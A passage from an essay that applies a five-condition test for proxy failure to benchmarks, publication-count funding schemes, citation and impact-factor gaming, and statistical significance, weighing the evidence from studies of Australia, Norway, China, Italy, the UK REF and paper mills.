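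Marks agrees about bad metrics but wants Ngo to say what is wrong with this one. Two other researchers raise specific doubts. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the test models will differ too much from the most dangerous real cases. Fabien Roger expects most tools to expose a planted problem either almost every time or almost never, so building good test models matters more than raising a success rate from 50% to 60%.

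ImageNet's history partly supports Marks, because a crude score guided a decade of real progress. But ImageNet had 50,000 test images, and new photographs for checking the score were easy to find. Marks says that auditing has only one high-quality test model for open-ended investigations, which took 8 to 12 person-months to build, and that success on planted problems may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers who competed on that single model would probably learn its quirks. The proposal looks much better if researchers first build many test models and keep some of them hidden, as Kaggle does with its private scores. Even then, it would not address Ngo's worry about discoveries that no existing test can measure.

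### The five conditions

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. Researchers had strong reasons to raise their scores, and the scores rose, but accuracy on new images rose too. Kaggle's private scores give a similar result.

Chatbot Arena is harder to judge because people disagree about the goal. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit people's preferences. If votes are the goal, a model that wins more of them is better. Most users presumably also want correct answers, and voters cannot always check whether an answer is correct. The ranking affects companies' reputations, and one experiment found that training on Arena data can raise scores on Arena-style questions. But the experiment's only independent measure, MMLU, was just 0.6 points lower with 70% Arena data than with none, and a multiple-choice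 exam is a weak measure of how useful a chatbot is. Large companies may also rank highly because their models are better. The evidence that the ranking is biased is stronger than the evidence that models have been harmed.

Benchmarks with leaked answers come closest to passing because Cursor's restricted runs provide an independent measure. Those runs suggest that leaks can cause benchmarks to rank models in the wrong order, but they don't suggest that the models got worse.

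## Funding and bonuses tied to publication counts

A government that pays universities for papers has no check on their quality as simple as the one available to image-recognition researchers, who could check their scores by collecting new photographs. Most studies of these schemes instead use citations, which are an imperfect measure of quality but usually not what the scheme paid for.

### Australia's formula

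In the early 1990s the Australian government began to distribute part of its research money to universities by formula. At first the formula counted only the money a university had raised elsewhere. Universities started to report their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate students to the formula.

Linda Butler of the Australian National University calculated how much government funding a publication earned an Australian university. In 1996 the government distributed AU$32.1 million on the basis of 42,259 weighted publications, or about $761 each. By 2002 it was distributing far more money by formula, and an article earned $3,307. A book counted as five articles. Butler points out in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that an article in *Nature* earned a university no more than one in an obscure journal.

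At first, well under 1% of universities' operating grants depended on publications. The formula covered research money that was about 5% of those grants, and publications determined only about an eighth of the formula's main fund.

Butler then tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a journal database compiled by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI). She divided the journals into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles.

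| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 (%) | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2 | +28 |
| Second quarter | −8 | +15 |
| Third quarter | +22 | +55 |
| Bottom quarter | −4 | +100 |

Several other explanations fit the evidence poorly. The many colleges that became universities after a 1988 reform accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers grew no faster than before. Output from hospitals, government laboratories and the national research organisation CSIRO, which were all outside the formula, shows no turning point in the same years. Growth also sped up in nearly every field.

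Academics may have moved papers from unindexed local journals to ones indexed by ISI, which would have added to Butler's count without their writing anything extra. Each move would also have saved the university some paperwork, because universities had to prove to auditors that a journal used peer review unless ISI indexed it.

In 1999 the government proposed to drop publications from the formula, because counting them had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The universities' association objected. Over half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, were getting more than the standard 10% of their share of the main fund through publications, and one was getting over 40%. The government backed down, and publications stayed in the formula until 2017.

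### Did the impact of Australian research fall?

The better-known part of Butler's case concerns citations. Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) uses relative citation impact, a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2.8% of the papers and 2.5% of the citations scores 0.89. Australia's share of papers had risen by 25% in a decade, but its impact ranking in Butler's international comparison fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler concluded that the main cause was an evaluation culture that rewarded publication counts with little regard for quality.

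Fourteen years later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series. Contrary to Butler's conclusion, both Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research rose after the reforms in their data. They add that a decline is hard to find even in a reconstruction of Butler's data, and that any effect of such funding on quality is positive.

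Much of the disagreement is about dates. The fall from sixth to tenth place was over by 1993, when universities first reported their publications, and two years before those publications earned any money. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science* says Butler's earlier report found that citations kept pace with publications in the 1990s but did not regain the ground lost in the second half of the 1980s, which also suggests that the decline came before the funding. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019), Butler replied to the reanalysis that universities had known about the changes and responded well before they took effect. That is plausible for a year or two, but harder to believe of a decline that began in the late 1980s, when, on Butler's own figures, universities' share of papers in the least cited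 journals was falling slightly.

The citation window also matters. Butler's 2004 chapter counts papers and the citations to them within the same five years, so papers from the last year have had almost no time to be cited. Suppose every paper gets one citation in each year after it appears. With steady output, the average over a five-year window is 2.0 citations per paper. If output grows by 6% a year, roughly the rate at which Australian universities' indexed output grew in the 1990s, the average falls to 1.88 because more of the papers are new. This is a 6% drop with no change in the papers' quality. World output was also growing, so the effect on a relative measure would be smaller. A longer series that gives each paper the same time to collect citations avoids the problem.

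Averages and totals can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a university has 60 papers in well-cited journals, with 10 citations each, and 40 in little-cited ones, with 2 each. The average is 6.8. If the first group grows by 20% and the second by 75%, total citations rise from 680 to 860 while the average drops to about 6.1. The average drops because the little-cited group grew faster, even though no papers were lost or got worse. Some of Butler's critics in Australia made much the same point when they called the extra papers good news. This does not fully reconcile the two sides, though, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average rose.

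Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, found a similar split in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions with a larger share of papers in top-quarter journals published fewer papers, while regions with higher citation impact tended to publish more. These correlations between regions show nothing about a funding formula, but they show that measuring quality by the journal can give a different answer from measuring it by citations to the article.

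The *Journal of Informetrics* printed several replies to the reanalysis. Butler rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal is a low-quality paper, and pointed out that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, though growth there was slower. Diana Hicks's reply, whose title begins "What year?", concerned the problem with the dates. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to explain how the two sides came to disagree and, according to Gareev and Peker, thought that the reanalysis somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

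Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider, and separately Jochen Gläser, were more concerned with causation. Gläser called the dispute a fight on "epistemological quicksand". A formula can change a national total only by changing what individual researchers do, so a convincing account has to show how the incentive passes from the ministry to the laboratory and how researchers' responses then change the total. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and evaluation, sets the same requirement. National trends alone cannot meet it, whether they rise or fall.

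Australia's funding formula probably raised the number of indexed papers and shifted the growth towards less cited journals. There is little evidence that it made Australian research worse.

### Norway weights its papers

Norway's planners knew about Australia's mistake and tried to avoid it. Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014) describe the resulting system in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*. Committees in each subject sort journals and book publishers into two levels, with the upper level limited to about a fifth of the subject's publications. An article earns one point at the lower level and three at the upper level, and the points are divided by the number of authors. If an academic has enough material for either one strong paper or two routine ones, Australia's formula would have paid twice as much for the routine papers, while Norway's gives three points for the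 strong paper and a total of two for the routine ones.

The indicator distributed only about 2% of the funds for universities and colleges, but publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012, and Norwegian papers in the Web of Science, the successor to ISI's databases, rose by 69%. Some of this growth had begun earlier, and research spending also rose sharply, though not as fast as points. The payment per point fell over the same period, but growth did not slow. Perhaps the attention the indicator drew mattered more than the money. Aagaard and colleagues found departments setting targets for individual researchers and circulating comparisons of their points, although the indicator's designers had said not to use it to judge individuals.

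Most of the increase came from people who had rarely published. The number of publishing researchers almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about a fifth. Citation impact stayed stable at a rather low level by international standards, and there was no sign that researchers were splitting studies into smaller papers.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Australia and found in Norway neither the fall in impact nor the drift towards weaker journals that Butler had reported for Australia. Norway's weighting may not explain the difference. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström objected that the article's own evidence contradicts the claim that Norway's model worked better, and Schneider and colleagues published a one-page reply. If van den Besselaar and colleagues are right that impact never fell in Australia, there was no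 harm for Norway's weighting to prevent. The weighting also brought no obvious improvement. Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, which is about Denmark's version of the model, calls the rise in Norway's citation impact "meagre".

In 2016, Norway changed how it divides points among authors because critics said the old rule penalised collaboration. Under the new rule, a university receives points according to the square root of its share of the authors. If two academics at different universities each write a paper alone, each university earns one point. If each adds the other's name, each university gets √0.5, or about 0.71, points for each of the two papers, for a total of 1.41. Under the old rule, the total would still have been one. *The new Norwegian incentive system for publication: from bad to worse* (2016) warned about this incentive to add co-authors.

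### Cash for papers

A cash bonus rewards an author more directly than a funding formula, which pays the university money that the author may never see. Since 1989 Spain has paid researchers salary supplements for articles in prestigious journals, roughly those in the top third of their subject by citations. Butler cites a study that found Spanish output rose well above its earlier trend. Osuna, Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2011) disputed that the supplements explained the growth, and attributed it to rising research budgets and staff numbers.

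In *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan compared countries' submissions to and acceptances by the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009, as governments and institutions introduced different rewards. Having both counts made their data unusually good for separating effort from success. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but no matching rise in acceptances. Career rewards, such as promotion, were more strongly associated with acceptances.

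The bonuses offered in China make the extra submissions easy to understand. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities for *Publish or Impoverish* (2017). Bonuses for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, and a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned about $44,000 on average in 2016. Even a 1% chance of earning that average is worth $440 to an author, who has to do little more than reformat the manuscript. The journal's editors and reviewers then spend time on the 99 in 100 submissions that fail. The smallest bonuses create a different incentive, because an author can collect them repeatedly for papers that are easy to publish.

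Promotion rules can also reward whatever is easiest to publish. In Indonesia, government guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are usually shorter and accepted faster. Purnell found that the share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above global norms. No other country in South East Asia showed the same pattern, so the growth of the indexing databases probably did not cause the rise. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

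### China ends the bonuses

In February 2020 China's ministries of education and of science and technology told universities to stop paying bonuses for papers and to stop using the number of indexed papers as a direct basis for hiring and promotion. Evaluators were to read a few representative works instead, and the science ministry wanted at least a third of these, in principle, to come from Chinese journals.

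China's output did not fall. The US National Science Board counted nearly 900,000 science and engineering papers from China in 2022, over a quarter of the world total. This is weak evidence against the idea that bonuses were keeping output high, because papers that appeared in 2021 or 2022 often came from projects that began under the old rules, and China was still adding researchers and money. A university can also stop paying for papers but still promote the people who have published the most.

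Committees that want to avoid counting papers need another shortcut unless they read the work. In *Sorting Out Journals*, Jing Wang, Willem Halffman and Yuehong Zhang (2023) describe how lists of approved and discouraged journals have proliferated in China. A panel that checks five representative papers against such a list has replaced one proxy with another and still hasn't judged the papers.

The reform applied to all of mainland China at once, and the pandemic began in the same months, so comparing the years before and after cannot isolate the reform's effect. Comparing universities that had paid large bonuses with those that had paid little or nothing would be more informative. If the bonuses mattered, the first group should have changed more.

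### Britain pays for judged quality

The Research Excellence Framework (REF), which replaced Britain's earlier assessments in 2014, gives less reason to publish a lot. Its panels grade each output from one star to four, and England's funding formula pays only for work with three or four stars. In 2014 a university normally submitted four outputs for each academic it entered, so a fifth paper earned nothing unless it was better than one of the four. In 2021 the requirement was an average of 2.5 per academic. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports a cap of this kind.

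Academics and universities still respond in other ways. A study that Purnell cites found that journal articles rose from 57% of the work submitted in 2001 to 77% in 2014, while the shares of books, chapters and conference papers fell. Part of that shift may come from how universities select work, since they submit the types that they expect panels to grade highly.

Publication timing changes as well. A letter in Times Higher Education's *In response* reports that about 10% of the outputs in the 2014 exercise dated from the first year of the period and about 25% from the last, and attributes the difference to the deadline. An even spread over six years would have put 17% in each. Moqi Groen-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term Incentives of Research Evaluations*, found that British papers published shortly before a deadline drew fewer citations than those published soon after one. Authors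 may have hurried their work. Or they may have published weaker papers in time for the deadline without delaying others, in which case the deadline changed the order of publication and did no lasting damage.

Vassallo and colleagues studied economics and business by comparing British universities with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of outside institutions that estimates how they might have developed without the REF. They found no significant effect on output per author, and they did not find the shift from economics towards business topics that some academics had feared. However, the REF may have concentrated excellent research in elite universities.

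*Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015), which is mainly about business and management research, argues that the grading system has pushed scholars into standardised, easily graded work. It also cites a report that Britain's citation impact rose between 1991 and 2008 and overtook that of the United States. Most of that gain was in the natural sciences, so both claims could be true.

Ministers paused preparations for the next exercise, REF 2029, in September 2025 after complaints about a plan to give more weight to research culture. Under the rules announced that December, outputs count for 55% of the result, impact outside academia for 25%, and strategy, people and research environment for 20%. Outputs counted for 60% in 2021.

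### What defenders credit to these systems

Supporters of performance-based funding usually defend it for the benefits they hope it will bring, rather than for the crude count itself. Those listed by Checchi et al. (2019) include more accountable institutions and better information for planning. Experts convened by the European Commission concluded that allocating even a small share of funding this way can improve performance, but warned that a system focused on research can marginalise teaching and work with the rest of society.

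Norway offers the best example of a gain. A count of papers can help a department that starts well below its limits, as in Neth's model, and Norway had many academics who published little or nothing. After Norway introduced its indicator, far more of them published, and citation impact did not measurably fall. Denmark copied the indicator although its research was already well cited, and the Technical University of Denmark complained that it was being rewarded for something it already did. The complaint was partly self-serving, since a citation-based formula would have suited the university even better, but the same formula does do less good, and carries more risk, where people are already working near the limit of what they can do well.

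### How the cases fare on the five-part test

Whether the first condition holds depends on what the government wanted. Butler says that Australia meant its formula to reward quality, so the goal was separate from the count. Norway wanted more research activity and Spain wanted more international publication, so an increase in their papers is closer to success than to gaming.

All the schemes tie money or careers to publication counts, and publication rose under most of them. There is fairly good evidence that Australia's formula contributed, because hospitals and government laboratories did not show the same jump. There is no similar comparison for China's bonuses. In Norway, growth had started earlier and funding was also increasing, so the size of the scheme's effect is uncertain.

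The standard story fails on the fourth condition. Australia's relative impact fell mostly before the formula paid for publications, and the later reanalysis found that it rose afterwards. Norway's barely changed. Franzoni and colleagues found that submissions rose without a matching rise in acceptances, which shows that authors and reviewers wasted effort but is little evidence about the quality of the papers journals published. The papers rushed out before British deadlines come closest to a measured loss of quality, but they were produced under a system that pays for quality and limits how many papers are assessed.

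The Australian case also fails the fifth condition on quality. Butler's comparison with other sectors covers only the number of papers and where they appeared. Showing that the formula made research worse would require a similar comparison of the research itself, such as blind readings of papers from universities and government laboratories before and after 1995.

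## Citation counts and journal impact factors

Authors can inflate citation counts by citing themselves and their friends, and editors can do so by asking authors to cite a journal. Citation counts still look harder to inflate than publication counts, which authors can raise by writing another paper even if no stranger uses it.

### Self-citation in Italy

Local appointments in Italian universities had a reputation for favouring insiders, so a 2010 law required anyone who wanted a professorship to qualify nationally first. From 2012, candidates in most scientific fields normally had to beat the median of existing professors on at least two of three measures: articles, citations and a version of the h-index. Self-citations counted, so a candidate who cited ten of their earlier papers in each of three new articles gained 30 citations.

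Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation rose strongly after the new rules, mainly among assistant professors, associate professors and less cited scientists, who had the most to gain. This pattern is better evidence of a strategic response than the rise alone, because longer reference lists would have increased self-citation among full professors too.

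Scientists also have good reasons to cite themselves. Someone who spends ten years on one protein has to refer to the earlier experiments, and a productive author has more earlier work to refer to. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) allowed for much of this in a study of over 15,000 Italian professors by controlling for the number of papers each professor could have cited, the number of co-authors and how specialised the professor was. They still found that self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average. The effect on total citations was probably small. If a fifth of a professor's citations were self-citations, such a rise would increase the total by only about 2%, though that could still matter to a candidate just below a threshold.

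Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked at the whole country. They defined *inwardness* as

citations that a country's papers receive from that country / all citations that they receive.

Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other G10 countries, a group of large research nations including the United States, Germany and Japan, from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness diverged from that of the other countries after the new rules. They think the most likely explanation is that Italian researchers cited themselves strategically and formed citation clubs.

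Inwardness is a crude measure of such behaviour because it does not separate self-citations from citations of good papers by unconnected researchers in the same country. International collaboration can also raise it. If one Dutch–Italian team cites another, the citation counts as domestic for both countries. Baccini and colleagues point out that Italy collaborated less than the other countries, which makes this explanation unlikely, although the growth of collaboration matters more here than its level.

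Baccini and Petrovich (2023) later studied 50 countries and found that country self-citation had fallen in most but followed an unusual path in twelve, including Italy, Russia, Indonesia and Egypt. They attribute the unusual paths to policies that reward citations. But China is not among the twelve, even though its universities pay large bonuses. The studies of individual Italian professors are more convincing because they compare people who faced different incentives under the same law.

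### How editors raise an impact factor

Journal editors can pressure authors who want to be published into citing the journal. For *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. They counted a request as coercive if the editor asked for more citations to the journal without saying that the manuscript had missed anything or naming relevant work. About a fifth of the 6,672 respondents said this had happened to them. Most disapproved of the practice, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known to coerce authors. Editors seemed more likely to coerce junior authors and to target papers with few authors.

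Most of the people Wilhite and Fong contacted did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so, so the true share could be lower. The survey also misses pressure that editors never state. *The power of citation* (2026) describes researchers who feel they should cite the target journal at the start of the introduction, as a signal to the editor. It also points out that a journal's papers often cite each other simply because they belong to the same field.

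A small number of extra citations can change an impact factor a lot. Suppose the journal in the earlier example, with 700 citations to 200 citable items, publishes 100 new articles this year.

| What the editor does | Calculation | Impact factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 / 200 | 3.50 |
| Gets each new article to add two citations to the journal's recent work | 900 / 200 | 4.50 |
| Had run 40 of the 200 items as commentary, which does not count as citable | 700 / 160 | 4.38 |
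| Both | 900 / 160 | 5.63 |

Nobody has improved an article in any of these rows.

In 2007, two editors of *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, a journal on speech and voice, protested against impact factors by publishing an editorial that cited every article from the journal's previous two years. Its impact factor rose from 0.66 to 1.44. The denominator, the number of citable items, can matter just as much. According to Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), the impact factor of *Current Biology* rose from 7.0 to 11.9 in a year, while the number of citable items listed for 2001 fell from 528 to 300. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* wrote in 2006 that their first impact factor could have been anything from under 3 to 11, depending on which types of article counted as citable.

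Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, withholds them from journals with extreme citation patterns, such as an unusually high share of citations from the journal itself, or *citation stacking*, in which one journal supplies a large, concentrated share of another's recent citations. Four Brazilian medical journals lost their impact factors in 2013 after publishing articles full of references to one another's papers. One of the editors explained that a government agency rated graduate programmes by the impact factors of the journals in which their students published, and that this drove good papers away from Brazilian journals.

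In June 2025 Clarivate withheld impact factors from 20 of more than 22,000 journals, up from 17 the year before. Few journals are such extreme cases, but the rules can't be used to count the editors who raise their journal's impact factor by a few tenths of a point and stay within the normal range. Clarivate also stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers in 2025, according to *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. In that field, about 90% of retracted papers were still cited after retraction, and 35% were cited more than before.

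### Citations for sale

Google Scholar, a free search engine that calculates h-indices, counts citations in almost any document that looks like a paper. Woelert (2026) recounts in *Why Citations Are Moribund* that the researcher Reese Richardson used it in 2024 to give a cat named Larry an h-index of 11. Eleven fake documents that all cite the same eleven fake papers are enough to produce that score.

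People can buy citations instead of writing fake documents themselves. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes a search of over 1.6 million profiles for odd patterns, which led to a company that had supplied citations to one of the scientists profiled. The researchers invented an author, used a language model to write 20 papers in that author's name, and bought 50 citations.

Some methods of inflating citation counts leave no visible trace in the article. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) describes references in white type, which software can read and people cannot, and "sneaked references", which exist only in the data a publisher sends to an index. The second method needs help from somebody on the journal's side. Suspicious citations alone do not prove that the person who benefits from them arranged them. The Scientist reports on plagiarised preprints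 by non-existent authors that seem designed to raise citation counts. Two of the researchers investigating these preprints point out that someone could also use the method to discredit a colleague.

Citation manipulation is equally hard to prove when the people involved are real. Fisch (2026), in *Uncovering a “citation ring”*, describes allegations about a computer scientist who published more than 440 articles in ten years with over 1,000 co-authors. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined public information about the articles' editors. She concluded that the scientist and the co-authors had passed review assignments among themselves and told other authors to cite the group's work. The scientist categorically denies any coordination or pressure.

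Clarivate checks for similar patterns before it publishes its annual list of highly cited researchers. Woelert writes that in 2025 Clarivate listed about 6,900 people and excluded about 2,400 for anomalies such as implausibly high output. That is roughly one exclusion for every three names on the list, a far higher proportion than among journals. The list covers only people with extreme citation counts, so manipulation is probably more common there than among ordinary scientists.

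*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) compared 9,431 pairs of authors in the same subject with similar h-indices over five years. In each pair, one author published mostly in the least influential quarter of journals and the other mostly in the most influential quarter. The first group cited co-authors at 6.7 times the rate of the second and exchanged citations at 4.7 times the rate.

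The underlying rates are less alarming than these ratios. On average, the rate of citing co-authors was very low in both groups, at 0.0040 in the first and 0.0006 in the second. The comparison is also partly circular. Spanakis and colleagues measured a journal's influence by the citations it receives from other influential journals. Journals in a small, isolated speciality will score badly on that measure, and researchers in the speciality will also cite each other a lot because few other people work on the subject.

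Spanakis and colleagues' software also flagged 277 authors with extreme patterns, 93.5% of whom came from the low-impact group. But it flagged authors who scored far above the high-impact group's average on a combination of features that included citing co-authors and exchanging citations. Since the low-impact group did more of both, it was bound to supply most of the outliers. The largest cluster, of 23 authors, is more suggestive because citations flowed in bursts from authors at its edge to a few at its centre. Spanakis and colleagues stress that their labels describe positions in a network and do not imply misconduct.

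### Highly cited cancer papers with few readers

Adrian Barnett, a statistician at the Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues looked for manipulation in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, using 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023. They posted their study as a preprint in May 2026 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October.

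*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a language model trained to recognise the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers. The model compares a paper's title and abstract with those of retracted paper-mill products. It also flagged many papers in which other researchers had found incorrect genetic sequences or cell lines, although it had no access to that information.

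The model flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%. They appeared in 19 of the 20 journals, according to *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint. Flagged papers tended to cite other flagged papers, which Barnett attributes to paper mill customers buying citations along with the paper. The team estimates that such papers raised the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*'s two-year citation rate, a measure similar to its impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. The journal's publisher is reviewing the findings.

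In the published version, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), suspect papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years, but had fewer readers and online accesses. Papers that attract unusual interest should normally have more of both.

Adam Day, who founded the research-data company Clear Skies, objects that the model sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett accepts this but does not think it changes the overall trend. If the mistakes are random, Barnett is right, and the true citation gap is larger than the measured one. Suppose that unflagged papers average 10 citations and flagged ones 20, and that a quarter of the flagged papers are genuine and also average 10. The fake ones must then average about 23. Non-random mistakes are a bigger problem. The model may flag genuine papers on fashionable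 genes because paper mills copy their style, and fashionable topics attract citations anyway. The low readership counts against this explanation, since people would presumably also read papers on a fashionable topic. QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026) refers only to "likely manipulation".

Other researchers have directly checked the science in one of these journals. Many cancer experiments use short strands of DNA or RNA to detect or switch off a particular gene. If the strand doesn't match that gene, the experiment cannot show what the paper claims. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* identified 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer* with at least one wrongly identified sequence. These papers had 7,932 citations in total, an average of about 87 each, and 33 had at least 100.

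*Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* found that the journal's retracted fakes drew 2.1 citations a year and comparable papers drew 2.2, with no clear difference in how often people opened them. Someone using citation counts to judge the quality of these papers could not have told the fabricated ones from the real ones.

### Did citations ever measure quality?

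Citations probably never measured quality very accurately. In 1965, long before most universities used citations in promotions, the sociologist Norman Kaplan questioned whether they reflect careful acknowledgement of earlier work. But in 1967 the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole found that among 120 American university physicists, honours correlated more strongly with how often a physicist's work was cited than with how much the physicist had published.

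The best recent comparison of citation counts with expert grades is *In which fields do citations indicate research quality?* (Thelwall et al., 2023). It covers 87,739 articles from Britain's national research assessment and adjusts citation counts for field and year. The correlation was positive in every field, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. Even at 0.5, citations account for only about a quarter of the variation in grades. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent.

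Citations agree with the panels more closely for whole departments than for individual papers. Traag and Waltman (2019) found that in physics, clinical medicine and public health, the agreement for departments was close enough to make citations a possible alternative. Errors in judging individual papers partly cancel out across a department, but manipulation does not if everyone there cites the same colleagues.

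Expert grades are also an imperfect check, because some of the British panels could see citation data and nearly all reviewers know which journals are prestigious. Some of the agreement may therefore come from experts relying on the proxy. Dougherty and Horne (2022) avoided this problem by judging research by its statistical errors, the strength of the reported evidence and the results of 190 attempts to repeat experiments in psychology and neuroscience. Citation counts and impact factors predicted these poorly and inconsistently.

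Testing whether the link has weakened since citations became a target requires repeating the same check in different years, which none of these comparisons does. Koltun and Hafner (2021) did this in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, using scientific awards as the check. The correlation between h-index and awards fell substantially, reaching about zero in physics by 2019.

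Koltun and Hafner link the fall in correlation to changes in authorship, although it looks like Goodhart's law. Large physics experiments produce papers with thousands of authors, each of whom gets full credit. If a paper has 3,000 authors and 500 citations, every author gains 500 citations, although an equal share would be 0.17. Dividing the credit among the authors restored much of the correlation. Large teams exist mainly because large detectors need them, so the decline in physics is mostly due to a flaw in the measure rather than gaming. In other fields, gaming and flaws in the measure are harder to separate. Australian scientists told Woelert and colleagues about 15 years ago that co-authorship was a "game" for increasing publications without doing much more work.

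Impact factors have also become less informative about individual papers. Lozano, Larivière and Gingras (2012) found that the link between a journal's impact factor and its papers' citations strengthened until about 1990 and has weakened since. They attribute the change to digital publishing. A scientist who finds papers through a search engine has less reason to care which journal they appeared in.

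### Replacing the metrics

A group of editors and publishers drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) at a cell biology conference in 2012. It asks institutions not to use journal impact factors to judge individual articles or scientists, or in decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in Europe in 2022, goes further. Its members commit to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, centred on peer review, and to avoid university rankings when they assess researchers. They may still use numbers "responsibly" to support that judgement.

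Thousands of organisations have signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), but there is still little evidence on whether signing changes who gets a job, and less on whether it improves the research. McKiernan and colleagues (2019) collected promotion documents from 129 American and Canadian universities a few years after DORA appeared. Among research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and 87% of those supported its use.

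Other reformers prefer to improve the formula. A common approach divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, then averages the results for each researcher. This removes the reward for volume, but it gives researchers a reason to stop publishing. *Metrics over Merit* (Ismailov, 2025), a partly satirical essay by a mathematician in Azerbaijan, illustrates the problem. Someone with three papers that score 2 and seven that score 0.1 averages 0.67, while a co-author who wrote only the three higher-scoring papers averages 2. Azerbaijan's science agency gives such averages great weight, so a new paper in a leading mathematics journal can lower its author's total score until somebody cites it.

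The main objection to removing metrics is that patronage will return. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion, 171 Dutch academics signed a letter warning that assessment would become more arbitrary. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) provide good evidence for their concern. In Spanish promotions where a lottery assigned the evaluators, having a co-author or former supervisor on the committee helped a candidate about as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in research output.

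Yet metrics have not removed favouritism where governments have introduced them. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019) used a similar lottery in Italy's national qualification, which had bibliometric thresholds, and found that evaluators still favoured applicants they knew. A threshold can exclude a professor's weakest protégés, but the committee can still prefer a connected candidate among those who pass. Excluding close colleagues from the committee addresses the problem more directly and works with or without metrics.

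### Applying the test to citations

Italy meets the first three conditions. The law tied careers to citation counts, and self-citation rose most among the people who could benefit, even after researchers controlled for several innocent causes. But nobody has shown that Italian research got worse. Self-citation made the count a slightly less accurate measure of how much other people used a scientist's work, and the distortion was probably small for most professors.

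The Brazilian journals are a clearer case of proxy failure. Their editors had a reason to want higher impact factors, and the extra references raised them without improving the cited articles, which had already been published. We can see this without an independent measure of quality. The references made the impact factor a less reliable measure, but how much this harmed science depends on how many people relied on it.

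The cancer study comes closest to meeting the fourth condition on a large scale, because it found high citations and low readership in the same papers. Readership measures interest rather than reliability, but the wrong genetic sequences in *Molecular Cancer* show that heavily cited papers in that journal can contain serious errors. Whether the fifth condition is met will remain uncertain until someone establishes how many of the 4,085 papers are fake. Even if most are, their buyers may have wanted a publication more than the citations that came with it.

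The long decline of the h-index in physics fails the fifth condition, because the growth of large collaborations explains most of it.

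## Statistical significance as the test for publication

In psychology, medicine, economics and many other fields, a result usually has to pass a statistical test before a journal will publish it. The goal is to publish findings that are true and worth knowing, and the proxy is a p-value below 0.05.

### What a p-value measures

A *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the *null hypothesis* is true, meaning that the effect under study does not exist. Suppose 50 people take a memory drug, 50 take a placebo, and the first group remembers more words. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 3% of such experiments. It does not mean there is a 3% chance that the drug does nothing. To work that out, one would also need to know how plausible it was, before the experiment, that the drug worked.

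By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended 1 in 20 as a convenient limit in a 1925 handbook, and journals gradually came to treat it as the mark of a finding. Editors had a sensible reason to prefer significant results. When a small study finds nothing, either the effect does not exist or the study was too small to detect it, and readers cannot tell which. A cut-off is also quick to apply, even for an editor who knows little about the subject.

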